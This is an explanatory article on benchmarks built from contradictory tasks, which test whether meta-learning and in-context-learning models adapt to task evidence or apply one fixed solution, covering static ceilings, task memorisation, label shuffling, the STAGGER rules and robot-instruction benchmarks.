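# Benchmarks built from contradictory tasks: testing whether a model adapts or applies one fixed solution

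## What are contradictory tasks, and why test a model with them?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare models. Most benchmarks pair each question with one correct answer, so a model can do well by using answers, or a rule for producing them, that it learned in training. A benchmark of contradictory tasks prevents this by using the same input in several tasks that have different correct outputs. The model has to work out which task is current from examples, feedback or instructions. Researchers use such benchmarks to find out whether a model adjusts its answers to what it has just seen. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't show this, since 90% correct could come from stored knowledge, learning during the test or a mixture of the two.

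A toy case with four symbols and two output labels shows the mechanism.

| Symbol | Correct label in task A | Correct label in task B |
|---|---|---|
| circle | 0 | 1 |
| square | 1 | 0 |
| triangle | 1 | 0 |
| star | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the two tasks come up equally often and the model is given only a symbol. There are sixteen ways to assign one fixed label to each of the four symbols, and each averages 50% accuracy. For example, a rule that copies task A scores 100% in A and 0% in B, and a rule that matches A on three symbols scores 75% in A and 25% in B.

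The model now gets one labelled example from the current task, such as a circle with the label 0. Only task A labels the circle 0, so this one example determines the labels for the square, the triangle and the star, although the model has seen none of them labelled in this session.

That inference works only because the model has already learned that A and B are the only candidates. If all sixteen assignments were possible and equally likely, the circle's label would carry no information about the other three symbols. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *From Approximation to Emergence* that many rules can fit every example in a prompt and still give different answers for the next input. How much a model can infer from an example therefore depends on what its training has led it to expect.

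### The terms

The *input* is whatever the model has to respond to, here a symbol. A *task mapping* is the rule that gives the correct output for each input in a task, so each of the two label columns in the table is a task mapping. Tasks are *contradictory* when their mappings require different outputs for the same input. In meta-learning, research on training models to learn new tasks quickly, the usual term is "mutually exclusive", as in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019). *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) illustrates the idea with pictures of animals, where one task requires 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and the other requires the reverse.

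*Task evidence* is whatever reveals the current mapping, such as labelled examples, feedback on earlier answers or an instruction. A *static solution* is one fixed rule from input to output that ignores task evidence. The sixteen rules above are the static solutions to the toy problem. *Adaptation* is a change in a model's answers to the same input, caused by task evidence and in the direction the current task requires. The direction matters because a model that flips its answers at random after every example has changed its behaviour without adapting. A model that always answers 0 for a circle has not adapted either, even though it is right about circles whenever task A is current.

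*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews the two ways a model can adapt. One way changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), for instance, training searches for starting weights that need only a few small corrections, computed from a new task's examples, for the model to perform that task. The other way leaves the weights alone and puts the evidence into the model's input. For example, a language model can see a few English words with their French translations and then translate a new word. Researchers call this in-context learning. As Zhao describes it, the weights then hold a general procedure, while the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it reads, hold what it has extracted about the current task. Contradictory tasks can test either kind of model, because the test depends only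 on the model's answers.

"Static" here means that a model's predictions don't depend on the task's examples, not that its weights are fixed. A model that learns from its context is also a fixed function, with the context as one of its inputs. Rajendran and colleagues describe all of meta-learning this way, with the meta-learner as a black box that takes a task's examples and a new input and returns a prediction. The box doesn't need to change between task A and task B. In the toy problem, a short lookup table solves both tasks perfectly. Given a circle labeled 0, or any other example from column A, it returns the answer from column A. Otherwise, it returns the answer from column B.

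### The static ceiling

How well can a model do without adapting at all? Take one input, *x*. A static solution has to commit to a single output for it, and that output is correct whenever the current task happens to be one that requires it. The chance of being right is therefore the summed probability of all the tasks that agree on that output. The best static solution picks the output with the largest sum, does the same for every other input, and its accuracy is the average of those largest sums:

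$$\text{static ceiling}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{y}\sum_{t:\,f_t(x)=y}P(t\mid x)\right]$$

Here *y* ranges over the possible outputs and *t* over the tasks, and the sum includes only the tasks whose correct output for *x* is *y*. P(*t* | *x*) is the probability that task *t* is current given input *x*, and the symbol in front of the bracket means the average over inputs. Guessing at random among outputs can't beat this ceiling, because it scores an average of the sums, which can't exceed the largest sum. In the toy problem, each label has probability one half for every symbol, so the ceiling is 50%. If task A came up 70% of the time, the ceiling would rise to 70%, and a model could reach it by always answering as in task A.

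One minus the ceiling is what statisticians call the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach when the input does not fully determine the label. *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (2011) gives the formula as one minus the average, over inputs, of the largest label probability. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes how a defender can protect a dataset by deliberately raising its Bayes error, which lowers the best accuracy that anyone training on it can reach. In a benchmark of contradictory tasks, the error is unavoidable only for a model that uses the input alone. Good task evidence can remove it completely, and the benchmark can detect adaptation in the gap between the ceiling and the accuracy possible with that evidence.

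That room varies a great deal between sets of tasks. It is largest when each task assigns *K* labels to *K* classes by a uniformly random permutation. Each class then receives each label with probability 1/*K*, so all the sums in the formula are equal and the ceiling is 1/*K*. Mini-ImageNet, a common test of learning from a handful of images, shuffles labels this way in its standard form, as Rajendran and colleagues point out. With five classes per task, a static solution gets 20%. No other way of assigning *K* labels gives a lower ceiling, because *K* probabilities that add up to one cannot all be smaller than 1/*K*.

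Benchmarks with the same low ceiling can still require different amounts of evidence from a model. Five labels have 120 permutations, and a model needs labelled examples of four different classes to identify which one is in use. A designer could instead use only five of these permutations, each shifting all the labels by a different number of places. The ceiling would still be 20%, but a single example would identify the task.

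Tasks at the other end contradict each other only occasionally. Suppose two equally likely tasks agree on 80% of inputs and disagree on the rest. A static solution can get all of the first group right and, on average, half of the second, so it can score at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. Rajendran and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive if no single model can solve them all, so this pair qualifies just as fully as tasks A and B do. But it hardly tests adaptation, because a model could score 88% without using the evidence, and even perfect adaptation could add only ten points to the best static score.

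When the input reveals the task, the ceiling for a fixed solution rises to 100%. If the symbols are red in task A and blue in task B, for example, a red circle always has the label 0 and a blue circle always has the label 1, so no input has two correct outputs. A feature that reveals the task like this is a *task leak*. Yin and colleagues created one deliberately in a problem where models predict points on sine waves of different heights. When the input was only the horizontal position, two standard meta-learning methods used the examples and handled new heights. When the input also included a code for the wave's height, both methods learned to ignore the examples and did badly on the test tasks.

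An instruction such as "swap the two labels" also reveals the task, so counting it as part of the input would likewise raise the ceiling to 100%. The ceiling has a definite value only once the designer has decided what counts as input and what counts as evidence. That decision is not arbitrary, because cues differ in the information they provide. An ink colour or a code number can identify which of several familiar tasks is current, but it gives no hint of the correct outputs for an unfamiliar one. Labelled examples, or an instruction that spells out the rule, give information about how inputs map to outputs.

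Models sometimes stall at the static ceiling during training. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on three tasks that each randomly assigned different labels, from a set of 32, to the same 64 classes of items. Each problem showed the model four labelled items from one task and asked it to label a fifth. The fifth item's class was absent from the four examples, so copying a label from them didn't help. Accuracy first levelled off at 30–40%, while the network attended only to the fifth item and not to the examples. Accuracy then climbed to about 75%, and finally to 100%.

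The researchers explain the first plateau as roughly one chance in three, since there are three tasks. If each task's labels are drawn independently from the 32, two of the tasks will occasionally give a class the same label, which raises the expected ceiling from the formula to about 36%, in the middle of the observed range.

The 75% plateau shows why a score above the ceiling should be read with caution. At that stage the network had begun to use the labels in the context, but not to connect them to their items. Minegishi and colleagues used a simplified version, with two tasks that share no item–label pairs, to explain why this helps. With two possible labels, a static solution gets 50%. If one of the two appears in the context, the model can rule it out, because every item has its own label and this one must belong to another item. The network was therefore using evidence about the task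 to improve its answers well before it could work out the mapping from complete examples.

### Contradictory tasks and tasks that are merely different

Many varied collections of tasks contain no contradictions. A test that mixes French vocabulary with long division has two very different task mappings, but no input belongs to both, so a model that has learned both subjects can tell from the question alone which mapping to use.

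Rajendran and colleagues built a mathematical version of this situation. They divided the range from −5 to 5 into ten intervals separated by gaps and gave each interval a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift, making ten tasks with different rules. A single continuous curve can still solve all ten tasks by following the right wave inside each interval and bridging the gaps. In terms of the formula, the position *x* determines the interval and therefore the task, so the static ceiling (or its counterpart for numerical predictions) is a perfect score. If the waves had covered the same stretch of the axis, the curve would have needed several values at the same position, which is impossible.

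Contradictions also arise without anyone designing them. In *Subjective Learning for Open-Ended Data*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) give the example of internet pictures, where one source labels a red ball "red" and another labels it "sphere". A single model trained on both sources ends up split evenly between the two words. They define the *mapping rank* of a dataset as the smallest number of functions that together cover all its input–output pairs. Rank 1 means that a static solution exists. At any higher rank, a single deterministic model must make errors, however large it is. The ten sine waves on separate intervals have rank 1, and tasks A and B have rank 2. Adding tasks raises the rank only if they bring further conflicting outputs.

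The rank shows whether tasks contradict each other, but it is a poor measure of how severely. The pair that agrees on 80% of inputs and the pair that disagrees on all of them both have rank 2, though their ceilings are 90% and 50%. The contradiction is also milder when tasks share few inputs. If two equally likely tasks disagree about every input they share, but shared inputs make up only a tenth of the test, the ceiling is 95%. The number of tasks in a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it tests adaptation. A hundred tasks with recognisable inputs may show that a model has stored a hundred skills, which is worth knowing, but a static solution could in principle do the same.

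The ceiling also depends on the set of tasks, so it may be very different for the training tasks and the test tasks. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, a network had to estimate how far an object in a picture had turned from its reference position. Each object was a separate task with its own reference position. The 50 training objects looked different from one another, so the network could identify each object from its picture and memorise all 50 reference positions. That knowledge was useless for the 15 test objects, because a picture of an unfamiliar object doesn't show which way its reference position faces. The network could learn that only from labelled examples.

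## What goes wrong when the training tasks do not contradict each other?

A meta-learner trains on many small tasks, each with a few labelled examples and some further inputs to answer. Training rewards correct answers to those further inputs, with the aim of teaching the model to use the examples so that it can do the same on a new task. But if one function can answer the inputs of every training task, the model can get the same reward by learning that function and ignoring the examples.

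Researchers guarded against this problem before it had a name. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) trained a network with an external memory to label handwritten characters, with each correct label arriving one step after its character. They reshuffled the labels for every new task so that the network could not slowly store the pairing of characters and labels in its weights. With five classes per task, the network labelled 82.8% of characters correctly the second time a class appeared. A feedforward comparison network stayed between about 19% and 24%, even on a class's tenth appearance, which is roughly the static ceiling of 20% for five shuffled labels.

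In 2019 Yin and colleagues deliberately removed such safeguards and described the resulting failure, which they called the memorization problem. This failure is *task-level memorisation*, in which the model stores a solution to all the training tasks in its weights and ignores the task evidence.

### Complete memorisation

In the extreme case, which Yin and colleagues call complete memorisation, the model satisfies

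$$I(\hat{y}^{*};\,\mathcal{D}\mid x^{*},\theta)=0$$

Here *D* is the set of labelled examples from the current task, *x\** is a new input from that task, and *ŷ\** is the model's prediction for it. *θ* is the meta-parameters, meaning everything that training has stored in the model, which in MAML is the starting weights. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another when everything to the right of the bar is already known. So the equation means that, for a given input and trained model, the task's examples have no influence on the prediction.

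In the toy problem with two equally likely tasks, a model that always answers 0 for a circle satisfies the equation. The lookup table that solves both tasks violates it, because its answer for a circle could be either label until an example shows which task it is. The mutual information is therefore one bit.

Ignoring the examples is harmless if the input alone also determines the correct answer in new tasks. It does damage when the examples contain information about the correct output that the predictions don't reflect, as in pose prediction, the test with rotated objects described earlier. Yin and colleagues express this by comparing the quantity above with the same quantity computed for the correct output *y\** instead of the prediction.

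A meta-learner that has memorised its training tasks has stored whole functions, so it can label new pictures from those tasks correctly and fails only when the task itself is new. In ordinary overfitting, a classifier stores the labels of particular training pictures and fails on new pictures of the same things. The standard check for overfitting, which holds back some pictures from each training task, would therefore miss task memorisation, and entire tasks have to be held back to detect it.

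Rajendran and colleagues later separated this from a second failure, which they call learner overfitting. The model does use the examples in its training tasks, but in a way that doesn't carry over to new tasks. Both failures produce a good training score and a poor test score.

### The experiments

Yin and colleagues tested MAML and a second meta-learner, the conditional neural process (CNP). A CNP condenses the examples into a summary, and a network then makes the prediction from that summary and the new input.

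Their simplest test was the sine-wave problem in which the input includes a code for the wave's height. Training used 20 heights between 0.1 and 4. Each test wave could have any height in that range and came with a randomly chosen code, so its height could be inferred only from the examples. In the harder of two versions, CNP had a mean squared error of 0.91 and MAML 0.46. Always predicting a wave of average height would give an error of about 0.67, so CNP did worse by relying on the code than it would have by predicting the same curve every time.

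MAML did better because it computes its weight updates from its errors on the examples, so it cannot ignore the examples altogether. On the training tasks, a memorised solution makes almost no errors, so the weights barely move. On a new task, the errors are large and the weights do move, but training never prepared the starting weights for such updates. A CNP has no built-in correction, so if its predicting network never learned to use the summary of the examples, it ignores the summary on new tasks too.

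The methods ranked similarly on the pose problem, which uses images. The researchers rendered 100 images of each object, from aeroplanes to sofas. Each task supplied 15 images of one object, labelled with its angle on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean squared error on the test objects was 5.39 for MAML and 8.48 for CNP. If the angles are evenly spread, answering 5 every time gives an error of about 8.3, so CNP did no better on unfamiliar objects than a constant guess. Yin and colleagues' regulariser reduced the errors to 2.26 for MAML and 2.89 for CNP.

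Two standard ways of limiting overfitting helped much less. Weight decay, which keeps all the weights small, reduced CNP's error to 6.86, and a method that adds learned noise to all the weights reduced it to 7.73. The networks that memorised the tasks had lower training error than the ones that learned to adapt, so choosing between them by training error would have meant picking the wrong one.

The largest effect came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Characters normally get new labels in each task, but here each character kept one label from 1 to 20 throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels of all 1,200 training characters. The test then used unfamiliar characters, with one labelled example for each of 20 classes. MAML got 7.8% right, compared with 5% for guessing. With the regulariser, it got 83.3%.

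### Accuracy before adaptation

MAML's starting weights can make predictions before the model has seen any examples from the current task. If those predictions are already correct, their accuracy can't come from the examples. Yin and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on the training tasks before adaptation with accuracy on new tasks after adaptation.

| Test with fixed labels | Model | Training tasks, before adaptation | New tasks, after adaptation |
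|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example each | MAML | 99.2% | 7.8% |
| | MAML with regulariser | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example each | MAML | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| | MAML with regulariser | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples each | MAML | 21.0% | 41.6% |
| | MAML with regulariser | 20.2% | 53.8% |

After adaptation, MAML and the regularised model both scored close to 100% on the training tasks, so the usual training score did not distinguish them. On Omniglot, adaptation contributed less than one percentage point of MAML's score, compared with about 95 points of the regularised model's.

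High accuracy before adaptation is good evidence of memorisation, but low accuracy doesn't show that the model adapts well. With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, ordinary MAML started near chance but still finished 12 points behind the regularised version. It used the examples, but less effectively on new classes. Accuracy before adaptation is also uninformative when labels are shuffled, because a fixed solution then cannot beat chance, whatever the network has memorised.

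### Random relabelling

The usual shuffling procedure gives classes contradictory labels across tasks, but it also mixes the classes into new combinations, so each task has a different set of classes to tell apart. Rajendran and colleagues separated the two effects by training MAML on Mini-ImageNet in three ways. With fixed groups of five classes and fixed labels, accuracy on new classes was 30.2%. Keeping the groups but shuffling the labels within them raised it to 42.7%, and drawing new groups as well raised it to 46.0%. Contradictory labels thus accounted for about four fifths of the gain.

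They also found lower scores with fixed groups for two other methods, matching networks and prototypical networks, and concluded that the problem is general. Their figures suggest that these two methods instead lacked variety in their training groups. Both methods label a new picture by comparing it with the examples and taking its label from them, so they have no way to memorise the labels, and renaming the classes only renames the answers. Shuffling labels within the fixed groups left the scores unchanged at 33.8% and 32.5%, and only new groups improved them.

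Compatible tasks do not always lead to memorisation. On Omniglot with five classes, Rajendran and colleagues got 98.1% with fixed labels and 98.7% with the usual shuffling. They attributed this to plentiful training data, but they also stopped training early, and the test on which MAML had scored 7.8% had 20 classes. On Mini-ImageNet with fixed labels, some of their networks memorised the tasks and others showed learner overfitting, though only the random seed differed.

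*Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argues that contradictory labels are an "effective but short-lived" remedy for memorisation. On five-way tasks using photographs of birds, a simplified version of MAML trained with fixed labels was 28% accurate before adaptation. With shuffled labels, its accuracy began near the 20% expected by chance, jumped after one weight update, and hardly changed over the next four. The researchers interpret the jump as a sign that the memorised solution has come back.

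The curve alone doesn't establish that. The network could only have risen above chance by using the labels in the examples, and MAML is designed to learn quickly. It may have stored good descriptions of the birds and needed one correction to attach the current labels to them. But a network can still take a shortcut when tasks contradict each other, by memorising a list of the tasks and using the examples only to pick one.

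Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that does not change the data. Besides adapting the full network, they adapt copies from which they have deleted the weights that matter most to the current task. Each copy then has to rebuild part of its solution from the examples. With a mid-sized network and one example per class, this raised accuracy on new bird species from 68.1% to 72.1%.

### Limiting what the weights can store

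Shuffling works only when labels are arbitrary. An object's angle is not arbitrary, and neither is the right prescription for a set of symptoms, another case that Yin and colleagues discuss. They therefore left the tasks as they were and penalised the information stored in the network's weights. They reasoned that a network that has memorised 50 reference positions must store all of them in its weights, while a network that works out each position from the examples does not need to, so the penalty should favour the second network.

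To apply the penalty, they replace each affected weight with a bell curve whose centre and width the network learns, and draw the weight's value from that curve. The training objective becomes

$$\text{prediction loss}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the training tasks. In the second, *q*(*θ*) is the learned distribution of the weights, and *N*(0, *I*) is a standard bell curve centred on zero. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q*(*θ*) departs from *N*(0, *I*). A weight that matches the standard curve is pure noise and stores nothing, so the second term penalises every departure from the curve, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

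The penalty applies only to the weights that process an input before the network uses the examples. The weights that adapt are not penalised, so the network incurs a smaller penalty by getting information from the examples than by storing it. In the sine-wave problem, the weights attached to the height code shrank almost to zero. The penalty's strength, *β*, needs tuning. If it is too small, the network still memorises, and if it is too large, the network can't store enough to interpret its inputs.

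Yin and colleagues also tried applying the limit to the activations, by passing each input through a noisy bottleneck. Whether that prevented memorisation in the pose problem depended on the learning rate. They suspect that the network sometimes computed the memorised answer first and sent only that through the bottleneck, since a single angle contains little information. Limiting the weights prevents this, because the function that produces the answer is itself complicated. They also bounded the error on new tasks by the average training error plus a term that grows with the divergence and shrinks with more tasks and more data per task.

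These results show that contradictory tasks are not the only way to force adaptation. The fixed-label Omniglot tasks were fully compatible, so a static solution existed throughout training. The regularised network still learned to use the examples, because regularisation penalised the static solution more than it penalised adapting.

The size of the benefit depends on the test. When Rajendran and colleagues retested the pose problem, removing weight decay cut ordinary MAML's error from 5.39 to 3.74, more than half the distance to the regularised result of 2.26. They also had difficulty reproducing the 2.26, even with the public code and settings from the original researchers, though they say they may have set something else wrongly. On Mini-ImageNet with one example per class, the regularised score of 43.6% was only slightly above the 41.1% of a simple nearest-neighbour method. The Omniglot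 result is much harder to dismiss, because the gap is large and accuracy was 99.2% before adaptation.

### Creating contradictions where labels have meaning

Rajendran and colleagues took the opposite approach and added contradictions to problems where the labels can't be shuffled. For each task, they draw a random number, *ε*, and add it to every label, both in the examples and in the answers the model must predict. The same picture of an object then has different correct angles in different tasks. They compare *ε* to an encryption key, which the model can recover only from how the examples pair inputs with labels.

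Ordinary data augmentation has a different effect. Rotating a picture of a dog produces a new input, but the answer is still "dog" and the input still determines it. Adding *ε* keeps the input and makes its label uncertain. Rajendran and colleagues measure this with conditional entropy, *H*(*Y* | *X*), the uncertainty that remains about the label once the input is known. If the input and the altered label together determine both the original label and *ε*, then

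$$H(Y'\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+H(\varepsilon)$$

where *Y′* is the altered label. Choosing *ε* from four equally likely values, for example, adds two bits of uncertainty, and the model has to get those two bits from the examples.

In the pose problem, this lowered the error of MAML without weight decay from 3.74 to 2.34, about the level Yin and colleagues had reported for their regulariser. A handful of fixed values of *ε* worked best. Letting *ε* take any value in a continuous range added more contradiction and narrowed the gap between training and test error, but the networks no longer fitted even the training tasks well.

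In *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (2020), Yao, Huang and colleagues object that a model can learn to add a constant by changing a single bias term, so it learns little from the altered tasks. They want augmentation both to increase the mutual information between predictions and examples, which is zero under complete memorisation, and to add knowledge that improves the starting weights. Their method creates additional training data by blending a task's examples with its other inputs, and the corresponding labels in the same proportions. Their objection concerns how much a model learns from the contradictions, and the lower pose error shows that even a simple shift can make it use the examples.

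### Pushing the tasks apart inside the model

Contradictory tasks force a model into a different state for each task. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, tried to produce these different states directly, without changing the labels. For MAML, their regulariser rewards distance between the weights after the model adapts to different tasks. For a network with memory, it rewards distance between the network's summaries of different tasks' examples. The weights and summaries both depend on the examples, so a model that ignores the examples gets no reward. The preferred versions aim for a chosen ratio between this distance and the difference between the tasks' inputs.

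The regulariser raised MAML's accuracy from 22.5% to 58.4% on Omniglot with 20 classes, fixed labels and one example per class. It raised the memory network's accuracy from 23% to 59% with five classes and from 11% to 26% with ten. Shuffling the labels, which makes the tasks contradict each other, gave the same network 45% with five classes and 32% with ten, so the regulariser did better than shuffling with five classes and worse with ten.

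The five-class win is less impressive than it looks, because Santoro and colleagues had already reached 82.8% in a similar five-class test with shuffled labels. The MAML scores also had standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, and a poor choice of settings brought the regularised score down to 24.2%. The idea also has a weakness, because two sets of weights can be far apart and still give the same answers. The distance between weights is therefore only a rough measure of the difference in behaviour.

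Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn with Contrastive Meta-Objective*, train a meta-learner to produce different models for different tasks. They also train it to produce similar models from different samples of the same task, which discourages differences that come only from the choice of examples. Adding this objective to MAML raised its accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 48.75% to 56.25% with one example per class.

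Wu and colleagues wanted to improve meta-learning in general, not to fix memorisation, and they also applied the method to in-context learning. They trained small transformers to predict the values of a linear function from examples in the input, with a new function in each task. These tasks already contradict each other, since two functions usually give different values at the same point. The extra objective still cut the lowest error to 42% of what the same transformer reached without it, and the model needed four to five fewer examples to match the original transformer's best result.

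## How are contradictory tasks built?

The designer of such a benchmark writes several answer keys for one set of inputs. Writing the keys is easier than making sure that the task evidence, and nothing else, reveals which key is in use. The construction has six steps.

1. Choose inputs that can occur in every task, and draw them equally often in each. An input that is common in one task and rare in another is already a hint.
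2. Generate task mappings that require different outputs for many of the same inputs.
3. Remove task leaks. One check is to train a classifier to name the task from a single unlabelled input. If it beats chance, something in the input gives the task away.
4. Hold out some mappings for the test. A model that met every test mapping in training may only have to recognise the current one.
5. Compute the static ceiling for the test tasks and report it with the scores.
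6. Check that the evidence is sufficient. Any two mappings that are both possible must differ on at least one example that the model receives, or no model could tell them apart.

### A worked example: the STAGGER concepts

One of the oldest sets of contradictory tasks comes from Schlimmer and Granger (1986), *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, which used it to test STAGGER, a program that learned yes-or-no rules from a stream of labelled objects. Each object had a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a shape (circle, square or triangle), which gave 27 possible objects. At first the correct answer was "yes" for objects that were small and red. The rule then changed to "green or circular", and later to "medium or large". The program's accuracy fell immediately after each change, because the rule it had learned no longer matched the labels.

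The three rules sort the objects into seven groups.

| Objects | Number | Small and red | Green or circular | Medium or large | Best fixed answer | Rules it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small red circle | 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Small red square or triangle | 2 | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| Small green, any shape | 3 | no | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Small blue circle | 1 | no | yes | no | no | 2 |
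| Small blue square or triangle | 2 | no | no | no | no | 3 |
| Medium or large, and green or circular | 10 | no | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Medium or large, neither green nor circular | 8 | no | no | yes | no | 2 |

If all objects and all rules are equally likely, there are 27 × 3 = 81 combinations of object and rule. The best fixed answer is right under two rules for 25 of the objects and under all three for the other two, so the static ceiling is

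$$\frac{25\times 2+2\times 3}{81}=\frac{56}{81}\approx 69\%$$

The scores behind that average vary widely by rule. The best static solution gets 15 of the 27 objects right under "small and red", 18 under "medium or large" and 23 under "green or circular". A model could therefore score 85% on "green or circular" without using any evidence about which rule is current.

The ceiling for a static solution is close to the lowest that three equally likely yes-or-no rules allow. Every object has the same answer under at least two of the three rules, so a static solution can always get at least two thirds of the cases right. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) uses the same rules with only two colours and two shapes. None of its 12 objects has the same answer under all three rules, so the ceiling there is exactly two thirds. In the 27-object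 version, always giving the most common answer, "no", is right in only 45 of the 81 cases (56%), so it would be too low a baseline to compare a model with.

Two well-chosen labelled examples are enough to identify which of the three candidate rules applies. If the label for a large green square is "no", the rule must be "small and red". If it is "yes", a small green square separates the other two rules. Random examples are less efficient. One identifies the rule 31% of the time, and five, with repeats allowed, identify it 97% of the time. After one random example, a perfect reasoner who knew the three candidates would average 80% accuracy on the next random object.

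The program lacked this knowledge of the candidates, so it had much more to learn from its examples. It started with nine simple descriptions, such as "colour = red", and combined them into longer rules when it made mistakes.

Researchers use the name "STAGGER" for several sets of rules, so the name alone doesn't determine the ceiling. Even Schlimmer and Granger's *Beyond incremental processing* (1986) uses a different three, including "small or circular" and "blue or green". With only three rules, there are also few to hold out. In *Implicit Context-aware Learning and Discovery for Streaming Data Analytics* (2019), the original three appear twice, with 200 objects each time. A model that does well the second time may be reusing a stored rule.

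### Other ways to create the contradiction

A benchmark can make the same objects need different answers by changing the logical rule, as in STAGGER, or by changing the labels. Label permutation is the usual method for image classification, as in Santoro and colleagues' test with handwritten characters. It creates contradictions only if the designer draws a new permutation for every task. The Omniglot test that MAML memorised omitted this step by design. Other benchmarks give language models arbitrary label words, or change the inputs by random projection or pixel permutation.

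Contradictory tasks can be built from meaningful relations between words. The correct answer for "hot", for instance, depends on whether the task is to give an antonym or a synonym. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, used many such functions to build TaskBench500. These include word relations from the dictionary database WordNet, facts from Wikidata and four random relations that pair each word with an arbitrary other word. A program combines these into more complex tasks. For example, chaining "father of" with "occupation of" gives the task of naming the occupation of a person's father.

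In TaskBench500, a model learns what each task is from a training set. The researchers adapted the language model T5 to each task separately, either by changing all its weights or by training only 100 artificial prompt words placed before the input. In tasks on single words, the test words never appeared in the training set. This is a fair test for antonyms, because a model can learn from the training pairs that the task is to give opposites. But pairs from a random relation contain no information about new words, so these tasks can test only how well a model memorises the pairs it has seen.

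Accuracy also depends on the size of the training set. When Li and colleagues cut it to 32 examples, the models with all weights trained fell from 46.9% to 33.6% on the basic tasks and from 21.5% to 5.7% on tasks with word sequences.

Another experiment mixed two tasks in one training set, with equal numbers of examples from each and no sign of which task an example came from. The models therefore had to learn one compromise between the two mappings, and it favoured whichever task was easier to learn rather than reflecting the equal mixture. After training on antonyms and entailments (words whose meaning follows from another word, as "sleep" follows from "snore"), the models were tested on new words, where they gave antonyms 13% of the probability and entailments 8%.

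In word tasks, many words have several acceptable answers, and TaskBench500 gives credit for any of them. Two tasks therefore contradict each other on a word only if they share no acceptable answer for it. If they share one, a static solution can give that answer and be right in both tasks.

#### Reversing the goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions, so a designer can make two tasks contradictory by changing only the reward. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard pair of tasks in which the same simulated robot, under the same physics, must run forward in one and backward in the other. If the reward is speed in the required direction and the two tasks are equally likely, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that ignores evidence about which task it is in averages zero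 at best, because it loses in one task whatever it gains in the other.

Agents usually infer their task from rewards, but Ren and colleagues replaced the rewards with ten comparisons. In each comparison, the agent presents two recorded runs and learns which is better for the current goal. A reliable answer can eliminate half of the candidate tasks, so one answer is enough to tell forward from backward, and ten can pick out one task from 1,024.

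In the main experiments, the researchers made each answer wrong with probability 20%. A single comparison between a forward and a backward run therefore identifies the direction 80% of the time, while the majority of nine comparisons is right 98% of the time. Whether there is enough evidence depends on its error rate as well as its amount.

Errors in the answers also affect how an agent should search. A simple binary search, which discards a candidate task after one mismatch with an answer, did as well as the researchers' own method when the answers were reliable, but lost much more performance when some were wrong. The researchers' method keeps a candidate after a single mismatch and chooses comparisons on the assumption that up to two of the ten answers are wrong. When a person supplied the answers, 6.2% were wrong.

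#### Changing only the instruction

Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*, built contradictory tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They kept the scene the same and changed one part of the instruction (the action, the object, the spatial relation, the target or an attribute). For example, an instruction to put a bowl on a plate might become one to put it on a stove. A policy that relies on the scene alone would keep doing the original task.

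A language model proposed one change of each kind for 40 tasks, or 200 in total. The researchers kept the 130 changes for which the scene contained everything the new instruction mentioned and the simulator could check the new goal. The experiments used LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks with 34 valid changes, none of them to an attribute. Meaningful contradictions are thus harder to produce than permuted labels, and the ones that pass the checks may cover some kinds of change poorly.

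A robot can also sometimes complete both goals in one run, so a policy that always did both would succeed without using the instruction. Raghavan and colleagues therefore report *goal-switch accuracy*, the share of runs that achieve the new goal but not the old one.

The experiments compared eight methods for training a policy on one task after another. The best, DMPEL, succeeded in 81% of runs with the original instructions. With the changed instructions, it reached the new goal in 31% of runs, and its goal-switch accuracy was 22%. Some failures may reflect poor motor skill, since the checks did not establish that the arm could physically do what the new instruction required. But poor motor skill doesn't explain why the robot still achieved the original goal in 45% of runs. The experiments used a small policy trained by imitation, so the figures may not apply to the large models that now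 control some robots.

### Task leaks in practice

Whether tasks contradict each other can depend on what the agent observes. Meta-World is a collection of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, and its ML1 test uses one kind of task, such as pushing an object, and changes the goal position. According to *Benchmark Descriptions*, the documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Meta-World, the agent does not receive the goal position and has to find it by trial and error. If it did receive the position, a single policy could solve every version of the task by pushing the object to the given coordinates, so the static ceiling would be 100%.

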